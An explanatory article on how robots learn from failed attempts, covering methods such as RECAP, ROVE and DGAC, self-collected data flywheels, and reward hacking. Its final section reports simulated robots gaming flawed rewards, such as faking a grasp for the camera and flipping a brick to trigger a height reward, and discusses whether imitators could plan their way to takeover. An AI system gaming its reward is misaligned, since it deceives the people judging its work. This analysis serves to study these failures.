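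The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. Most of the remaining failures with boxes happened because the robot ran out of time. In the company's longer runs outside these tests, one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption.

These gains are large for tasks with so many steps, but they compare the robot with earlier versions of itself, so they don't show that it works faster than the people who taught it. The closest thing to a human comparison comes from Amin and colleagues, who remark that with T-shirts and shorts, people found it hard to provide corrections as the robot's speed approached that of the expert who had collected the data. This suggests that practice made the robot about as fast as a skilled teleoperator on that task. RL Token's Ethernet result is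 better evidence that learning from reward can make a robot arm faster than a skilled teleoperator.

To test whether the labels were a good way to use the value function, the team trained policies with two other methods on the data from the T-shirt task. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) copies every action but gives more weight to those with a high advantage. It reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower than RECAP's. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can change in one update. The team had to make that limit very tight to keep training stable on old data, and the policy did not perform well. Neither method clearly improved on the policy the robot had before practice.

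Both rival methods used data collected by RECAP's improving policies, which was probably better than what they would have collected themselves. But they started from π0.6, an earlier model trained without advantage labels, so some of RECAP's lead may come from its better starting point.

### The robot's own attempts and the human corrections

In most of these tests, the robot learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections at the same time. RECAP uses the value function to label the robot's own actions but always labels a teleoperator's correction as positive, on the assumption that an expert knows what to do. Amin and colleagues expect corrections to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find by itself. The robot has to learn fine details such as speed from its own attempts, because taking over mid-task is disruptive and even experts don't always do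 it well.

The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence that a robot can improve without corrections. Both rounds used only attempts the robot made alone, and they raised the success rate above 90% and throughput by half. For the 2026 version of the paper, the team also trained a policy for this task on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, and it did worse than the full method. The team reports that whether corrections or the robot's own attempts help more depends on the task, and that using both generally works best. For espresso and varied laundry, the main results compare a robot trained on both sources with one trained on neither, so they can't show how much of the gain came from learning from failure.

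Another experiment tested whether practice could remove a specific bad habit. The researchers laid an orange T-shirt flat on the table in a position that often led the robot to fold it incorrectly. An attempt succeeded only if the collar ended up centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the paper, the robot learned this entirely from data it collected autonomously. However, the appendix to the 2025 version, by Amin and colleagues, lists about 1,000 autonomous attempts and 658 with corrections for the same test. The robot overcame the habit either way, but the possible use of corrections makes this weaker evidence for learning without human help than the other T-shirt experiment.

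RECAP still depends heavily on people, who judge every attempt, reset the laundry or coffee equipment for the next one, and step in to correct the robot. Amin and colleagues call its exploration "relatively naïve" because the robot finds new solutions only through human corrections and small random variations in its movements. They chose the number of bins, the thresholds and the automatic positive label for corrections because these worked, without systematically testing alternatives.

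### When the correction is clumsy too

Always labeling corrections as positive is riskier on a humanoid robot, as XPENG's *ROVE* experiments with the whiteboard and the toaster show. To take over, an operator in a virtual-reality headset must first match their body and hands to the robot's current pose, then work without a sense of touch. Even skilled operators often begin by hesitating, pulling the hand back or continuing a movement that is already failing. Under RECAP's rule, the robot would learn all of this as good behavior.

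*ROVE* divides each corrected attempt into three stages: the robot's own attempt, the operator getting used to the controls, and the recovery. It places the failure penalty at the end of the second stage, when the operator starts to make real progress. The robot's actions and the operator's fumbling get a low value because they lead up to a large penalty, while the recovery comes after the penalty and leads to a success.

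The stages alone don't solve the problem, because some recoveries are still much better than others. An ordinary value function averages over them. Suppose that half of the recorded recoveries from some position take another 100 steps and half take 500. The average value is −300. *ROVE* trains its value function to be optimistic by giving errors a weight of 0.7 when the outcome was better than predicted and 0.3 when it was worse. The value is then

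0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−500) = −220

A recovery must now exceed this higher standard to get a positive label. The value also stays within the range of what people and robots did in the data, so it doesn't depend on guesses about untried actions. For each task, the team added 180 videos of people doing it with their own hands, half of them failures, to give the value function more examples of near misses and recoveries.

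The position of the penalty seems to matter. In 20 attempts per version on the whiteboard task, the standard method succeeded 80% of the time. Success fell to 65% when the team used a longer lookahead to calculate the advantage, and to 50% when they also moved the penalty to the moment the operator took over. Some of this could be chance with so few attempts, but the lower success rate after moving the penalty fits the explanation, since the move would make the operator's fumbling count as part of a successful recovery.

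The XPENG team also trained a version of RECAP on the same robot data, and *ROVE* had a higher average success rate across the two tasks. The methods differed in how they trained the value function and in whether they automatically treated corrections as positive, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped more. People controlled the robot for less than 5% of the recorded time in the toaster task and about 25% in the whiteboard task. Success rose by at least 30 percentage points on both, so a robot can improve a lot when almost all of the recorded behavior is its own.

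### Constructing the action that would have worked

A value function can show that closing the fingers too soon was a mistake, but not what the robot should have done instead. If the robot made the same mistake at that point in every attempt, the data contain no better action to label as positive. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, try to construct one with Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), which replaces the actions in a failed attempt with actions that a computer model predicts would have worked.

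The method uses three networks. The policy proposes actions, a *dynamics model* predicts how the scene will look after an action, and a value function scores the predicted scene. The team first trained all three on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. They represent both human and robot actions by wrist position and how far the hand is closed, so what the networks learn from the videos can transfer to a gripper. The robot then made about 400 practice attempts in three hours, without a teleoperator, to adapt the dynamics model and the value function to its own body.

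For a moment in a failed attempt, such as a gripper that is about to miss a sock, DGAC works as follows.

1. It searches the successful attempts for a moment with a similar value and a similar-looking scene. If nothing is close enough, it leaves that moment uncorrected.
2. It generates several candidate actions by blending what the policy would do in the failed scene with what it would do in the successful one. The proportions vary from candidate to candidate.
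3. The dynamics model predicts the result of each candidate, and the value function scores it.
4. The highest-scoring candidate replaces the original action in the training data.

The policy then trains on the successes and the repaired failures, with advantage labels like RECAP's. Each task began with 25 demonstrations, followed by two rounds of 20 attempts. Across seven tasks on two types of robot, average success rose from 40.0% to 81.0%. The table compares DGAC with other methods on the five tasks that used a one-armed wheeled robot. Each percentage comes from 75 attempts.

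| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 41.3% |
| AWR | 60.0% |
| RECAP without human corrections | 61.3% |
| RISE, which adds imagined attempts from a video model | 76.0% |
| DGAC | 85.3% |

The third row is further evidence that grading a robot's own attempts helps, even with only 40 attempts per task. But when Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 as the policy, RECAP without corrections raised success only from 62.7% to 68.0%, a difference of four attempts out of 75, while DGAC reached 88.0%. The researchers argue that labels alone mainly teach the policy what to avoid, while DGAC gives it something to do instead.

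RECAP and AWR performed almost equally well here, whereas Amin and colleagues found RECAP far better. This may be partly because Chen and colleagues measured success but not speed, and AWR was too slow in the T-shirt test. Their version of RECAP also used no corrections and far less data than Physical Intelligence's, so the table doesn't show which full method is better. *RePO-VLA* (2026) similarly cautions that its results don't establish that either its own method or RECAP dominates, because it used an open-source reproduction of RECAP when the official code was not available.

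DGAC's corrections are only predictions, so the team tested some of them on the real robot. They put the robot back into 30 situations from failed attempts, had it carry out one correction, and then let the original policy continue. The robot completed the task 19 times with the highest-scoring correction, 10 times with a middle-ranked one, and once with the lowest-ranked one. The scores therefore helped identify useful corrections, but even the highest-scoring correction failed in 11 of the 30 situations.

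The method depends on choosing good corrections from the candidates. A policy trained on randomly chosen corrections succeeded 52.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for one trained on the same attempts without corrections. A bad correction teaches the robot a new mistake as if it were a repair. Directly copying the action from the similar successful moment also did slightly worse than using no corrections, at 58.7%, presumably because the objects were not in quite the same place.

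DGAC works best on small errors. The team sorted 37 failed attempts by how far the robot had strayed when the error began. All 14 of the small errors produced usable corrections, as did 10 of the 15 larger ones. In the other eight attempts, the task had become impossible to complete, so DGAC should have produced no corrections. It still produced some for three of them because its checks don't always detect irreversible changes. Those corrections made up about 7% of all the corrections used in training.

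Each correction also covers only 30 consecutive commands, which is too few when fixing the failure takes a long sequence of coordinated movements. Nobody had to show the robot what it should have done, but people still reset the scene after each attempt and recorded whether it had succeeded.

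## Can robots collect their own training data without a reward?

Learning from failure requires a steady supply of attempts, which a robot that works all day could provide. Robots gather data as they work, the data improves their policy, and the improved policy gathers better data, in a loop engineers call a *data flywheel*. A robot trained only by imitation can make and record attempts without a reward, but imitation gives it no way to tell which recordings to learn from. Laboratories that want the loop to improve the robot therefore have to add a way to judge the attempts.

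### The five steps of a flywheel

One turn of the loop has five steps.

1. Choose a task that is possible in the current scene.
2. Attempt it.
3. Judge the outcome.
4. Reset the scene for another attempt.
5. Retrain the policy on the new data.

A cloned policy can attempt a task, and engineers can retrain it on recordings of its own attempts with the usual cloning loss. Cloning doesn't help with choosing tasks, resetting the scene or judging the results. The robot can still improve if a person nearby chooses the tasks and resets the scene, but without a way to judge the attempts, there is no reason to expect retraining to improve the policy.

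In the cup example, the clone takes the handle 30% of the time and the less reliable rim 70% of the time. Suppose it makes 100 attempts and engineers train a new clone on all of them. On average, 30 attempts show the handle, so the new clone also uses the handle about 30% of the time. The share varies by chance, and each new clone starts from the previous one's share. After ten rounds, the share of handle grips will typically be about 14 percentage points from where it started, with no tendency to move toward the better grip. If the rounds continue long enough, one grip disappears for good, and there is a 70% chance that it's the handle. Deleting the failures before training each new clone would instead push the robot steadily toward the handle.

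### A flywheel that ran on rewards

QT-Opt's robots had only one task, so nobody had to choose the next one. The robot dropped each grasped object back into the bin so that software could judge the grasp by comparing images, and this also reset the scene. People replaced the objects every four hours during the working day. Three of the best policy's 28 apparent failures were successful grasps that the software had missed.

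A robot that learns from data it collects itself needs to start with a policy that succeeds occasionally. Kalashnikov and colleagues describe starting with a script that lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and lifted. They note in an appendix that the real robots began with an earlier learned grasping model instead, but that both starting points led to the same final performance in simulation. Later, the robots mostly followed the Q-function and took a random action 20% of the time.

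The variety of the data mattered as much as the amount. In simulation, the team compared data from the script with data from a half-trained policy. The script and the policy each succeeded in about 30% of attempts. The robot succeeded 20% of the time after training on 300,000 steps of scripted data, 37% after the same amount from the half-trained policy, and 86% after an even mix of the two. The script nearly always moved down at the start of an attempt and up at the end, so its data rarely showed what other movements would do, while the half-trained policy made many more kinds of mistake.

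On the real robots, increasing the number of stored grasps from 320,000 to 580,000 raised success by nine percentage points, to 87%. The final 28,000 grasps, which the robots made with the current policy, added another nine points. The comparison isn't controlled, because training also continued while the robots collected these grasps, but it suggests that a robot learns more from attempts that test its current policy than from attempts made with an older one.

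Google's next system, *MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021), ran the loop on 12 tasks at once with seven robot arms. The tasks included lifting any object, lifting a carrot in particular, and placing food on one section of a divided plate. QT-Opt's image comparison could show that the robot had picked something up, but not whether it was a carrot. So the team trained a *success detector*, a network that takes images from the end of an attempt and estimates the probability that the robot completed each task.

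To add a task, a person filmed examples of success, such as a plate with food on it, and of failure, such as food lying next to the plate. This took about half an hour and required no demonstrations of the task. When the detector misjudged situations the robots got into, people labeled more images and retrained it, using about 5,000 images per task in total. On images from a robot that wasn't used in training, the detector mistook at most 2% of failures for successes and missed at most 10% of successes on any task.

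To reset the workspace, the team joined two bins with a motorized hinge, which tipped the objects back into one bin. An attempt took about 25 seconds including the reset, so the seven robots could make about 23,000 attempts a day. They made nearly 800,000 in 16 months, which would have taken five weeks at full speed, so even this highly automated system was evidently not collecting data most of the time.

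The detector also let the robots use one attempt as training data for several tasks. A robot trying to lift any object sometimes picks up a sausage, which counts as a success at lifting a sausage. If it picks up something else, the attempt counts as a failure at that task. A policy trained on 12,000 sausage successes and 4,600 failures succeeded only 3% of the time. The full MT-Opt policy had the same successes but could also use as many as 740,000 failures from attempts to lift any object, and it reached 39%. It was also learning 11 other tasks, which probably helped, so the extra failures may not explain the whole difference.

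Once the robots had policies for some tasks, they could learn new ones in much less time. To teach them to pick up a cloth and to cover an object with it, the team used the existing lifting and placing policies for the first attempts. After 14,000 attempts, less than a day's work for seven robots, the success rates were 70% for picking up the cloth and 44% for covering the object. Another 16,000 attempts raised them to 92% and 79%.

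RT-1 needed no success detectors or automatic resets because people performed every step. Its 17 months of teleoperation produced about a sixth as many attempts as MT-Opt's seven arms made in roughly the same time. But RT-1 covered 744 instructions in kitchens, where objects could not simply be tipped back into their starting positions. At MT-Opt's rate of 5,000 images per task, success detectors for all 744 instructions would have required about 3.7 million labeled images, although similar tasks could have shared many of them.

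### Restarting the loop with imitation

Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCat*, came close to having a robot collect its own training data and improve from it through behavior cloning alone. RoboCat is a Google DeepMind model that controls several types of robot arm and is instructed with a picture of the finished task. To add a task, people record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, and engineers fine-tune the model on them. The fine-tuned robot then practices by itself, and its attempts go into the training data for the next version of RoboCat.

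Part of this loop works without knowing whether an attempt succeeded. The last image of any attempt shows something the robot did achieve, so engineers can use it as the goal image for that attempt. This is hindsight relabeling with an image instead of a caption, and it is the only way the team used failures. For a successful attempt, they could also use the last image of a different successful attempt, so that the robot would learn to do the task without reproducing one exact arrangement of objects. To identify the successful attempts, the team trained a classifier on recordings in which crowd workers had marked when the robot completed the task.

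Bousmalis and colleagues observe that programming a robot to reset a scene is often almost as hard as teaching it the task. They avoided programming resets by pairing opposite tasks. When the classifier detected that a gear was on its peg, the robot practiced taking it off, and it could then practice putting it on again.

In a small-scale test, a model trained on demonstrations of four new tasks plus the robots' own attempts did better on all four than a model trained on the same demonstrations alone. The full-size RoboCat usually matched or beat the fine-tuned policies that had collected its data. These experiments covered only one round of data collection and retraining, so they don't show whether the gains would continue. Some of the improvement may also have come from transferring the skills of single-task policies to the general model, without much improvement in the skills themselves.

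RoboCat's training uses only imitation, but Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge that "it, partially, implements a reinforcement learning loop". They point out that people start and stop the data collection and that the model doesn't learn while the robot is acting. Both differences matter for supervision, but the classifier's success labels still influence what the next version learns.

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), another Google DeepMind system, automated the choice of tasks for 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. A vision-language model described what each robot saw, and a language model suggested tasks. The system then rejected suggestions that seemed unsafe or impossible for a one-armed robot and chose how to carry out the rest. Before this check, 83% of the suggested tasks were feasible, compared with 52% when a program combined verbs with object names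 at random.

A human teleoperator, a simple picking script or RT-2 (the successor to RT-1) then attempted the task. RT-2 had learned by imitation, so its results show how well such a policy collects data in unfamiliar places.

| Controller | Attempts | Success rate | Approximate successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking script | 73,293 | 21% | 15,400 |
| Teleoperator | 3,060 | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | 44 |

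RT-2 succeeded about once in 21 attempts, so the team ran it less often. Keeping only the successful attempts would have left about 44 RT-2 recordings to copy. The script succeeded more often but could only pick things up. The teleoperators supplied most of the variety in movement.

AutoRT automatically scored how unusual each episode looked, which doesn't measure whether the robot succeeded. Ahn and colleagues tested the data by fine-tuning RT-1 with filtered cloning, which requires success labels. RT-1 then picked up objects at unfamiliar heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from none, and wiped a surface successfully in 3 of 10, up from 1. These numbers are too small to show that the data helped much. The team aimed to collect varied data and left closing the loop between data collection and model improvement to future work.

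### A general-purpose model as the judge

By 2026, a general-purpose vision-language model could, without any labeled examples from the robot's own workspace, judge whether a robot had completed a simple task. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one in FIND, a system that ran a robot arm on eight tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra compares pictures taken before and after each attempt and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure, for a reward of 1 or 0. Its classifications matched human labels on all 100 test pairs, and those of four other models matched on 95 to 98.

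Five years earlier, MT-Opt needed about 5,000 labeled images per task for this step. If general models judge other tasks as well as they judged these eight, RT-1's hundreds of instructions look like a smaller obstacle to learning from reward. But FIND's tasks were easy to judge because an open drawer or a cube in a bowl is visible in a picture, unlike the tightness of a screw.

GPT-5.6 Terra also identifies which of the eight tasks are possible in the scene, and it was right in 96 of 100 test scenes. FIND then favors tasks the robot does badly. Each task's weight is the robot's failure rate over its last 20 attempts at that task, with a small minimum. If only two tasks are possible, and the robot succeeds at one 90% of the time and at the other 40% of the time, their weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so FIND chooses the weaker task 0.6/0.7 = 86% of the time.

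The tasks come in opposite pairs, such as hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off, so FIND doesn't have to restore the scene. It picks another task that is possible in the scene the last attempt left. This wouldn't work for tasks that can't be undone, such as cutting a vegetable.

FIND uses RL to learn from its attempts. The underlying VLA, π0.5, is fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task and then stays fixed while a small network learns to correct its movements. The robot applies a correction only when a Q-function gives the corrected movement a sufficiently higher value than the original. Over five training runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9% in separate tests that people judged. Removing either the preference for weak tasks or the check on corrections made the gain much smaller.

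In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. In 21 of those cases, the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Fang and colleagues found that the robot mostly got stuck in positions its demonstrations barely covered, so a robot that can't recover from its own mistakes also struggles to practice alone.

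### Spreading people over more robots

A laboratory can also have each person supervise several robots. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised 12 robots. A floor operator walked among the robots, reset the scenes and used a small keyboard to call for help when a robot was about to fail. A teleoperator in a virtual-reality headset then took over that robot remotely. Skilled teleoperation can take weeks or months to learn, and with this division of work the trained person did not have to reset scenes. The floor operator saw the same mistakes on many robots and could set up scenes likely to cause them in order to collect corrections.

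HELP retrains the policy by imitation, but only on selected parts of each attempt. A learned model called VLAC-CUT divides each recording into stretches where the robot makes progress, does nothing useful, causes a failure or recovers from one. HELP keeps the progress and the recoveries and removes the rest. Filtering whole attempts instead would keep any fumbling that came before a success, and the next policy would learn to copy it.

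Zhai and colleagues also wanted to use the failures as negative examples, but found no reliable enough way to do this with their type of VLA. HELP therefore leaves the bad movements it recognizes out of training, whereas RECAP trains on bad movements with a negative label. VLAC-CUT also needed a large dataset for training and testing, with about 28,000 video records and 375,000 marked points of progress or regression.

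On four real tasks, HELP reached success rates of 80% to 95% and 1.7 to 4.2 times the original throughput. With the same number of human corrections, adding the parts of the robots' own attempts that a judge had selected raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the corrections alone did.

Humanoid plans to get its judgments from people who would be supervising the robots anyway. When a customer's supervisor steps in to rescue a robot, the company wants to count the intervention as a failure that the policy should learn to avoid. Every robot it sells could then supply training data without separate staff to label attempts. Humanoid also intends to store the attempts and pretrain its next model on them.

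The plan would give the robots a reward without requiring a success test for each task, but that reward would be unreliable. A supervisor who watches many robots may miss a failure, and a cautious one may interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. Interventions also become rarer as the robots improve. At Humanoid's target of 99.9% success, a tote-lifting robot would need a rescue once every few hours. A fleet of 100 such robots would still produce about 28 failures an hour, so the plan becomes more practical as the company sells more robots. So far, Humanoid has trained its robots with explicit success rewards, and it describes learning from customers' interventions as a future step.

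### The labor that remains

RT-1 needed one person for each robot recording a demonstration. With AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. HELP's two operators each looked after six robots. The systems did different tasks, so these ratios don't show which design is most efficient, but all three needed people nearby. QT-Opt's robots could be left alone overnight, but they only had to drop objects back into a bin.

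The amount of robot data can also understate how long people were involved. RL Token's Ethernet training used only 15 minutes of robot data but took two hours. Resets and computation presumably took up much of the rest. Methods that learn from less data would shorten the practice, but not the time it takes to unplug the cable and put it back after an attempt.

Some of the human labor comes before the robot starts collecting its own data. RoboCat's tasks needed at least 100 demonstrations each, and FIND used 400 in total. Both numbers are small compared with the datasets used to train the original models.

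### Scaling up human data instead

A laboratory could pay people to record far more demonstrations instead of having robots collect their own data. The person recording also chooses the task, notices whether it worked and puts things back afterward, so no one has to build a success detector or a motorized bin. But teleoperation is slow, and each person recording needs a robot.

People can collect training data without a robot by using handheld grippers. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) presents a VLA from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, trained on more than 100,000 hours (about 50 years of full-time work) of people handling objects with such grippers in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. The people wore cameras that filmed the scene from their point of view, and a vision-language model described what changed in each short clip. Labeling the entire collection took about two weeks.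 Xiaomi then trained the model on another 10,000 hours of data, most of it from robots, so that it could control real robot arms and follow ordinary instructions.

In the Xiaomi team's tests with up to 20,000 hours of data, the model became better at predicting human movements in recordings it hadn't seen as the amount of data grew. With only an eighth or a quarter of the data, its predictions improved at first and then got worse as it overfitted. Making the model larger helped less than adding data. Models with better pretraining also succeeded more often on real robots in unfamiliar rooms.

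After fine-tuning on an average of less than ten hours of data per task, the model succeeded 75% of the time on four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5. On the simulated benchmark RoboCasa365, it succeeded about 57% of the time, while the previous best was 46.6%. So imitation is still improving as datasets grow, and a laboratory that stopped scaling human data because of imitation's theoretical limits would give up gains.

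More human data may not cover the mistakes that a particular robot makes. A person holding a gripper may never tip a cup the way a robot does, so 100,000 hours of skilled handling could contain few examples of how to recover from it. Zhai and colleagues argue that operators can't foresee every unusual situation before the robot starts work. QT-Opt collected new grasps with its current policy, so its data included the errors that policy was making.

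A robot can also benefit from both human data and practice. Practice with a reward greatly improved π\*0.6, even though it had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. A larger human dataset might reduce how much practice a robot needs, since a robot that succeeds more often at the start has more successes to learn from.

### Practicing in a simulator

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder also expects imitation and reward to be combined, with most of the practice in simulation. He argues from the history of language models. Developers first trained them to imitate huge amounts of web text, then paid people to write better examples. The models still gave confident wrong answers and treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence. According to Vedder, developers mostly fixed these flaws with RL, which let a model work through a problem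 and scored it on the answer.

In Vedder's view, robotics is still in the imitation stage and has no equivalent of the internet to supply easily obtained data. Laboratories are collecting demonstrations at scale and using human corrections to improve the resulting models, much like DAgger. Vedder thinks this can't make robots reliable, because people would have to correct the model on every new task. He has "a high degree of confidence" in instead recreating real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, training the robot there with RL and then moving the policy back to the real world.

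A simulator would remove much of the labor of having robots collect their own training data. It can reset a scene instantly, run thousands of attempts at once and record exactly where every object ended up, which makes many tasks easy to score. But a language model trained on math problems faces the same kind of problem in use, while a robot trained in simulation has to handle real objects, and the simulator only approximates how a gripper touches and holds them.

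Humanoid's experience supports part of Vedder's case. The company develops its RL methods in simulation but trains the final policies on real robots, because it finds grippers, objects and contacts hard to simulate accurately across many workplaces. In Shi and colleagues' work, practice in simulation also helped far more with opening a real drawer than with pushing a real cube.

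## Does having no reward rule out reward hacking?

Every judge in a data flywheel scores the robot's attempts, and a robot that trains to raise a score may find a way to do so without doing its job, which is called *reward hacking*. Cloning itself largely avoids this problem because it doesn't train a robot, such as RT-1, to raise a reward. But laboratories also score demonstrations before training and policies afterward, and a clone can copy the shortcuts that people take.

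### What counts as hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a *true reward*, which measures what the designers want, with a *proxy*, the reward that training uses. If J is the average total reward a policy earns, the proxy is hackable when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

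The proxy ranks π′ higher even though π is better. Training that raises the proxy could therefore make the robot worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom lets the robot neglect the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one, so it is not hackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

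A proxy can also become hackable when the robot's behavior varies from day to day. Suppose the true value of cleaning the attic is 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, but the proxy gives 1 for each. If the robot cleans the same rooms every day, the proxy never ranks a worse choice above a better one. But cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten scores an average of 1.1 a day on the proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1. Their true values are 1.15 and 2, so the proxy ranks the worse option higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can mix its choices freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score.

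A hackable reward makes an exploit possible, but an agent trained on it may never learn the exploit. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and others deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings, and the trained agents exploited the flaws in five of them.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes this definition as too restrictive, since almost no realistic reward can pass it, and proposes a threshold instead. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, meaning that it tends to rise and fall with the true reward. It is then hackable, in the form given by *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), if

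J_true(best policy according to the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

For a robot, the reference could be the people who taught it. By this standard, an imperfect reward isn't hackable as long as a robot that maximizes it does at least as well as its teachers.

### The hidden gripper and the flipped brick

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a well-known case in which OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without writing a reward by hand. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each pair. A network learned a reward that fit these choices, and RL trained the policy to increase that reward. In one task, the researchers wanted the robot to grasp an object, but the reward depended on what looked like a grasp on video. The robot learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp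 even though the gripper held nothing. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated arm to stack one Lego Duplo brick on another. A reward of 1 for a finished stack taught the robot nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. The team therefore added a reward of 0.25 whenever the first brick was at least 3 centimeters above the table, assuming that the arm would have to be holding it. But the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, which was its underside according to Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) in *Specification gaming*. The robot learned to raise the underside by flipping the brick over, which was easier than picking it up.

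In another failure on the same task, some policies held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. Popov and colleagues eventually trained policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of tests, so the team could fix these flaws once it had noticed them.

RL found these exploits the same way QT-Opt found useful tricks such as tipping over a ketchup bottle. How well the reward describes the task determines whether such a discovery is an invention or an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so designers need more accurate rewards as RL improves.

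### Why cloning doesn't search for exploits

The argument that imitation prevents reward hacking goes as follows.

1. Reward hacking requires a score that can rise while the robot does its job worse.
2. It also requires training that searches for behavior with a higher score.
3. Behavior cloning searches only for agreement with the actions people recorded.
4. An exploit that nobody demonstrated therefore gains nothing.

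Suppose teleoperators record thousands of demonstrations of stacking bricks and never flip one over. With the reward that Popov and colleagues first used, flipping a brick raised the score from 0 to 0.25. If a policy trained by cloning flips the brick 10% of the time, it has only 90% of its probability left for the actions the teleoperators took. This raises its loss by −log 0.9, or about 0.11, so training makes flipping less likely.

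The cloning loss's penalty for flipping the brick can be small. Flipping it 1% of the time adds only about 0.01 to the loss, which covers only situations in the recordings. If the brick lands on its side, which it never did in the demonstrations, the clone may flip it by accident. But cloning doesn't use the reward that the flip would earn, so it won't make flips more common. For the same reason, it won't reinforce useful behaviors that the clone discovers by accident.

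The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that robots can exploit a reward in undesirable ways, and lists safety among the reasons to demonstrate a task instead of specifying it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, argues that imitation seems less risky because the system is trained only to match the demonstrations. The closest thing to reward hacking would be overfitting to them, which the essay calls "a relatively benign failure mode".

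Cloning doesn't push a robot toward new exploits, but the robot may still behave badly, because agreement with people is only a proxy for doing the job. In the earlier cup example, the cloning objective scored the teleoperators' mix of grips higher than a more successful policy that favored the handle. If agreement with people counted as a reward, it would therefore be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Perfect cloning would not meet the threshold for reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* with the teleoperators as the reference, because a perfect clone does exactly as well as they do. Real clones often do worse, but because of errors that training is meant to reduce.

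### Would a much more capable imitator stay safe?

Today's robot models imitate short movements, but a far more capable system might also imitate human planning. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that a system trained to copy human decisions would probably learn only an approximation of the planning behind them. For example, a person might plan only a few steps ahead, while the system learned to plan without that limit. It could then act dangerously without ever having had a reward. Krueger is very uncertain how much this matters, and notes that errors in copying may be harmless.

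Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply to this argument and five others in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation. They answer Krueger by saying that a system able to take over the world should also be able to tell human planning from perfect planning, and that training would favor the version that fits the data better. Their conclusion concerns only human extinction, so a robot that broke glasses because it copied careless teleoperators would still be safe in their sense.

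*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a more specific guarantee for an imitator that can hand control to its demonstrator. The imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that predicted the demonstrator's past actions well. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading candidates assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands control to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

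| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the handle | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Take the rim | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| Knock the cup off the table | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask the demonstrator | | | 25% |

The imitator never knocks the cup off the table on its own because candidate A rules that out. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control, it stays unlikely with the imitator in control, and that the imitator asks for help less often over time. The guarantee covers any exploit the demonstrator would almost never have carried out.

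The proof rests on three main assumptions:

- One of the candidates matches the real demonstrator exactly.
- The designers include enough leading candidates, which requires an estimate of how much weight the correct one had at the start.
- The world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

The last assumption is reasonable for a robot arm, since the same push moves a cup the same way whether a person or a network controls the arm. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the first is much less realistic, because no computer model will match a person exactly.

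The proven limit is also very loose. In a toy example, the imitator took over restaurant recommendations for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. But with the settings from this example, the formula gives a limit far above 100% for any realistic event, so it guarantees nothing about how often clients would leave.

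Behavior cloning trains one network and has no rule for asking for help, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. With HELP, for example, a floor operator had to notice that a robot was about to fail.

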